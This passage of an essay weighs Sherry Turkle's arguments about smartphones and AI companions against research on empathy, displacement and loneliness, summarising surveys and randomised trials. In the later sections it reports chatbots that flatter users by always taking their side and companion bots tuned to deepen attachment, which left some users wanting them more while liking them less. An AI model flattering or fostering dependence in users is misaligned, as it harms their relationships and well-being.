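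Turkle told MIT News that the decline in students' empathy showed up "in all the ways we know how to measure empathy". But the students rated their own empathy, and their ratings may partly reflect how people like to describe themselves. She also gave the period as twenty years, when it was thirty.

The timing is a bigger problem for her case. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and smartphones reached half of Americans only around 2013, so they can't explain most of the fall in empathy that Konrath's team had measured by 2009. Texting and early social media may have contributed, and the team partly blamed the internet. But Waytz and Gray list rival explanations, including growing individualism, political partisanship, changes in parenting and higher expectations of success.

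In 2023, however, Konrath and a different group of colleagues extended the series to 2018 and found that both concern for others and perspective-taking had risen since 2009. Two large national surveys of young Americans showed similar increases. Students' self-rated empathy therefore rose while almost all of them were acquiring smartphones. Something else may have raised it in spite of the phones, but the earlier fall is no longer good evidence against them. Turkle couldn't have known this in 2015. In her preface to the anniversary edition, she mentions neither the 40 per cent nor the camp, and relies on her own fieldwork instead.

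*We Need to Chat*, a review in The American Scholar, describes a University of Essex experiment that gives her stronger support. In 2012 two researchers had pairs of students talk for ten minutes, some with a mobile phone on a nearby desk. Those near the phone felt more distant from their partners and trusted them less. The phone affected intimate conversations much more than casual ones. The result fits Turkle's claim that phones spoil the time people spend together, and unlike the camp study, the experiment isolates the phone's effect.

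But she cited such experiments when she told MIT News, "So phones diminish empathy." A worse ten-minute conversation does not establish a lasting loss of the ability to feel for others. The New York Review's critic, who admired the book, thought her argument was weakest on this connection.

### Does time on a phone replace time with people?

Turkle's critics also think she cherry-picks by leaving out the research on displacement. In April 2012, within days of her *New York Times* essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci replied in *The Atlantic* that people who use social media tend to be more sociable offline too, and that television, suburbs and long working hours do more to isolate people. Jurgenson relies on similar findings but adds that the correlations hold only under certain conditions.

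Such findings weaken Turkle's case less than her critics suppose. Sociable people probably text more and go out more, so the two habits can go together even if everyone's texting reduces how much everyone goes out. Jean Twenge and colleagues found this combination in a 2019 study of American teenagers. Teenagers of the 2010s spent less time with friends in person than earlier generations had at the same age, but within any one generation, those who used social media more also saw their friends more. Turkle would expect the decline over time, although it could have other causes.

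In a 2018 experiment, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day for the average person. People spent more time socialising with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. So Facebook does displace some socialising, at least among adults, but a good part of the time it takes would otherwise go to other solitary entertainment. This is better evidence than either side had in 2012, and it doesn't fully vindicate either of them.

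### Has she raised an old alarm?

The policy analyst Adam Thierer uses "technopanic" for a moral panic about a particular technology, usually one that young people have taken up. The psychologist Amy Orben has described how such panics recur. A new technology spreads, parents and politicians worry, and researchers start studying it almost from scratch. They rarely have good answers before the next technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

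Turkle's critics often describe this pattern without using the word. In Techdirt's *The Latest Generation Of 'Get Off My Lawn!' Books*, the writer regretted that a once astute observer had joined the pessimists, and noted that people had made the same claims about the telephone. Stafford mentioned the printed book as well, and found it comic that Turkle now treats the phone call as the proper way to talk. In 2015 the sociologist Claude Fischer titled a blog post about her "Technology Trauma Yet Again", which delighted a contributor to The Society Pages. Technology and Society's review, *Reclaiming Conversation*, described Turkle's book of that name as important, but also as a diatribe "notably lacking in historical grounding". The reviewer recalled how disruptive the telephone had been, as the first invention to bring a disembodied voice into the home uninvited.

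This history is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove Turkle wrong. People were right to worry about some inventions and mistaken about others, and only evidence about phones can show whether the worry is justified this time. In her interview with Scientific American, Turkle explained what she thinks is new by contrasting print and television with devices that are "always on, always on you". That difference is real, since people didn't carry televisions into every conversation, and it makes the telephone on the hall table a poor comparison.

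Watters defends Turkle differently. She doesn't think Turkle is nostalgic for a time when relationships were whole and healthy. In her reading, Turkle's idea of a healthy self comes from psychoanalysis, and computers join trauma, loss and other things that have always threatened that self. If Watters is right, Turkle doesn't need a golden age, because she measures people against an ideal rather than against earlier generations. But this defence covers only part of what Turkle says. Turkle's claim that empathy has fallen is about history and has to be tested against historical evidence. Watters also has a criticism of her own, wondering whether Turkle's focus on individuals is why the work sometimes veers towards "white middle class anxiety".

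Reviewers have been kinder about the tone of her latest book, *Artificial Intimacy*. The *Los Angeles Times* called it "an alarming book, but not alarmist", in a line that her publisher quotes.

### Do 70 per cent of teenagers rely on AI for company?

The publisher has been less careful. In the advance description on NetGalley, a site that offers reviewers early copies, it stated that over 70 per cent of teens and nearly a third of American adults "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support", and that many prefer these relationships to human ones.

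The figure for teenagers almost certainly comes from a survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns on children and technology. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reported that 72 per cent of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. This broad definition included using a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as a companion. Of the teenagers surveyed, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month, and 13 per cent did so every day. Only 12 per cent used one for emotional or mental health support, and 9 per cent as a friend or best friend. The description therefore treated teenagers who had tried a companion as if they relied on one.

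The survey does not support the claim that teenagers prefer chatbots, either. Two-thirds found these conversations less satisfying than talking to friends, and 10 per cent found them more satisfying. The exaggeration began before the publisher's description. In Common Sense Media's press release for the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the organisation's head, James Steyer, spoke of a generation "replacing human connection with machines".

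The sentence is advertising copy, so it is poor evidence of how Turkle herself handles numbers. It doesn't appear on the publisher's main page for the book, which includes the warning about a lonelier generation but no figure for teenagers.

Robb and Mann's survey provides some evidence on whether AI companions displace friends. Among teenagers who had used companions, 80 per cent spent more time with friends, online or in person, than with the AI, and only 6 per cent spent more time with the AI. Most of them had therefore not replaced their friends entirely, though they could still be seeing them less than before.

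Another answer comes closer to Turkle's worry, as a third of users had at some point taken something important or serious to an AI companion instead of a person. In March 2026, a new survey of children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*, found that 37 per cent of those who used any kind of AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do.

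## Do AI companions relieve loneliness, as their defenders say?

Defenders of AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants, usually start with people who have nobody to listen to them. In July 2025 the psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *The New Yorker* that it would be wrong to deny the comfort of these chatbots to people, many of them old or ill, who have little hope of human company. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* makes the medical argument that doctors can diagnose loneliness and counsel patients about it but can't provide them with friends.

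Users also say that AI companions relieve loneliness. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) collected app reviews for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, including one by a user whose girlfriend had just left and who had "no one to talk to about this" except Replika, a popular companion app. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 3 per cent said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but a defender can fairly say that even a few such cases matter a great deal.

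None of this requires the machine to feel anything. De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, accepts that companions can't feel real concern. One participant in his research still found it "really amazing to have someone (or something...I guess?) listen". Kate Darling, who studies robots at MIT, compares them with animals in *The New Breed* (2021). People have long loved pets without abandoning each other, so she expects machines to add a new kind of relationship instead of replacing the old ones. She worries more about companies that exploit the attachment.

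Bloom also argues that loneliness hurts the way hunger does, and that the discomfort pushes people to seek company and to become better company themselves. He worries that someone whose chatbot removes the discomfort may stop trying to do either.

### Relief after one conversation

The defenders' best evidence comes from short experiments. De Freitas and colleagues began their project after the head of Replika and her investors told them that the app made people less lonely. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a stranger, on YouTube or alone with their thoughts, and rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who knowingly talked to a chatbot, about as much as among those who talked to a stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and people left alone with their thoughts felt lonelier. The groups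 were small, with 54 people in the chatbot group.

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether warmth matters. The researchers gave the same language model different instructions, so that some participants talked to a caring companion and others to a formal assistant. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, mostly because people felt heard by the companion.

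De Freitas and colleagues then had 314 people talk to a companion every day for a week. On average, each conversation lowered their loneliness score from 36.6 to 30.7. A control group of 362 only reported their loneliness once a day. The chatbot users were less lonely than the control group just after chatting, but the control group's loneliness also fell over the week, at least as fast as theirs. The researchers suggest that the daily questions may have felt like someone checking in. The companion repeatedly relieved loneliness, but there is little sign that the relief accumulated over the week.

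A chat could relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over months. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 50 every evening, and a chat brings it down to 44, but by the next evening it is back at 50. After three months of daily chats, she is no less lonely than when she started. Now suppose the chats also replace a few phone calls to friends, and this raises her usual level by one point a month. After six months, a chat takes her from 56 to 50. A before-and-after experiment would still count that six-point drop as a success, but she is now as lonely after a chat as she used to be before one. The chats could instead lower her usual level, if the relief gave her the confidence to ring a friend. Only longer studies can show which of these happens.

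### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Several randomised trials have run long enough to look for lasting change. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had new students text a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, text a fellow student they didn't know, or write one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the size of the changes.

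Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it behave more or less as if it wanted to befriend its user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). In a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned people to use ChatGPT in different ways (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025).

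| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference |
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Down about 2% with the chatbot, 2% with the journal and 9% with the student |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Befriending or aloof chatbot | No significant difference on a combined score for loneliness and social ties |
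| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Voice or text; personal, impersonal or free topics | Very small differences between conditions |

Li's result is the most informative because it includes a human alternative that costs almost nothing. Students were in a better mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, and the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. Yet only the students who texted a person became significantly less lonely. Li thinks this may be because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". But first-year students have possible friends all around them, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, says AI companions might still help more isolated people.

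Kirk and colleagues found something closer to what Turkle fears. The befriending chatbots lifted people's mood at first, but over the month the lift shrank and people grew sadder when conversations ended, especially with those chatbots. Across the whole trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The befriending chatbots neither measurably improved nor measurably harmed emotional or social health. People assigned to discuss their feelings ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to discuss British politics.

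Guingrich and Graziano's null result is a problem for both sides. Three weeks of using Replika didn't relieve people's loneliness, but it didn't damage their relationships either. It also didn't seem especially addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games in the study proved more habit-forming when the researchers checked four weeks later.

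The trial by Fang and colleagues combines an experiment with a survey of habits, which makes it easy to misread. The experiment compared nine combinations of voice or text and type of topic. At the end, people who spoke to ChatGPT were slightly less lonely than people who typed, and people given personal prompts were slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything. These comparisons aren't purely experimental, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, and voice users chose to talk for longer. Across all the groups, loneliness and time with other people both fell a little. But every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of these declines, such as the holidays.

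### Do chatbots make people lonely, or do lonely people use chatbots?

Fang and colleagues' most quoted finding, from the survey of habits, is that people who used ChatGPT more each day finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers let participants choose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from one to 28 minutes a day.

Even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, a survey would probably still find that heavy users are lonelier, because lonely people have more empty evenings and would use chatbots more. Fang and colleagues partly addressed this by allowing for how lonely each person was at the start. But that doesn't account for later events, such as a relationship ending in the second week, which may lead someone both to talk to the chatbot more and to feel lonelier by the fourth.

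Following people for longer gives some idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who turned to chatbots more for company felt more isolated later, and people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more. Both effects were small. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the relationship a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain both the isolation and the chatbot use.

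For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, the users most involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. Involvement in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second.

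Other correlational findings conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, especially among the loneliest. Who uses a companion, and why, may differ greatly between groups.

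One way to avoid the problem is to assign people at random to give up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked the assistants with a browser extension. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect). They also met more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely, although their general mood was no better.

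This is the strongest evidence so far that AI use can cause loneliness, but little of it concerns companions. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people who gave it up asked their families for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues instead. Chatbots can therefore displace human contact even when users feel no attachment to them. The result also has weaknesses, since participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, and more people dropped out of the one-day group.

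### Practice for human contact

Turkle dismisses the idea that people can practise on a chatbot and then turn to each other. An experiment by Dunn and colleagues is evidence against her view. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation, and the chatbot's encouragement didn't make the real conversation disappointing.

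But rehearsing one conversation is very different from spending months with a companion. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots were later more anxious in company. This is another correlation, so it can't show that the support caused the anxiety, but it is the opposite of what the practice argument predicts.

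Turkle also predicts that people who get used to chatbots will find each other disappointing. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some discussed personal matters with a chatbot that always took their side, and others with a neutral one. By the end, the first group were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people. This was apparently because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

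The effect is small, but it is in the direction Turkle predicted, and random assignment makes it hard to dismiss. The study compared two chatbots, so the harm came from flattery. A company could reduce flattery without giving up on companions, though Turkle would probably find that remedy inadequate.

### People with no one to call

The defence is most persuasive for isolated old people, but good evidence about them is scarce. *Wired for companionship* pools 19 studies of social robots for older adults and reports a substantial average reduction in loneliness of 0.59 standard deviations, but only eight of those studies had a control group. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pools ten studies and reports a smaller reduction between the start and the end. Such reductions may be partly due to the attention participants receive, as the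 control group in De Freitas's one-week study suggests.

*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* included only randomised trials and found three that measured loneliness, with 190 people in all. The average result favoured the AI agents, but it is so uncertain that the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. Nobody yet knows whether companions help the people whom Bloom and Dunn have in mind. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that she thinks of chatbots as potato chips, which are worth eating when nothing better is available but shouldn't replace better food.

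### Is feeling better the right test?

Better trial results would not have changed Turkle's mind. Her main reply is that feeling better is the wrong test, because the AI doesn't care about the user. De Freitas agrees that it doesn't, but they disagree about whether that makes the comfort worth less, which is a moral question that more data could not settle.

In one of De Freitas's own experiments, he and his colleagues told some participants that the chatbot was a person. Loneliness fell by almost ten points among the 32 who believed it. Turkle is right that relief isn't all that matters. If it were, a company would do nothing wrong by passing its chatbots off as people, and few defenders would accept that. But most users of companion apps know they are talking to a machine, and an adult who knows this and still finds comfort has a reasonable claim to decide what that comfort is worth. Turkle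 answers that knowing offers little protection, since people respond to a machine that says "I" whether they mean to or not. Researchers could test that claim, and Kirk and colleagues' finding of growing attachment lends it some support.

She also objects that companions give society an excuse not to provide human care. "Technology exacerbates the problem and then says only technology can solve it," she told Laine Perfas, calling this the industry's oldest game. She described a future in which community services have gone and people sit alone talking to something that isn't there, which she doesn't find dignified. Researchers could test whether companions displace human care by comparing care homes or health services that adopt them with similar ones that don't, to see whether staff hours, family visits or spending on therapy fall. None of the trials above measured any of these. Whether a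 society owes its lonely members human company, even when a machine would keep them content, is a moral question that no trial could decide.

Even if that claim is right, taking away a lonely widow's chatbot won't bring her a visitor tonight. Turkle's argument about cuts is a strong reason to pay for more carers and therapists, but a much weaker reason to withhold chatbots until that help is available.
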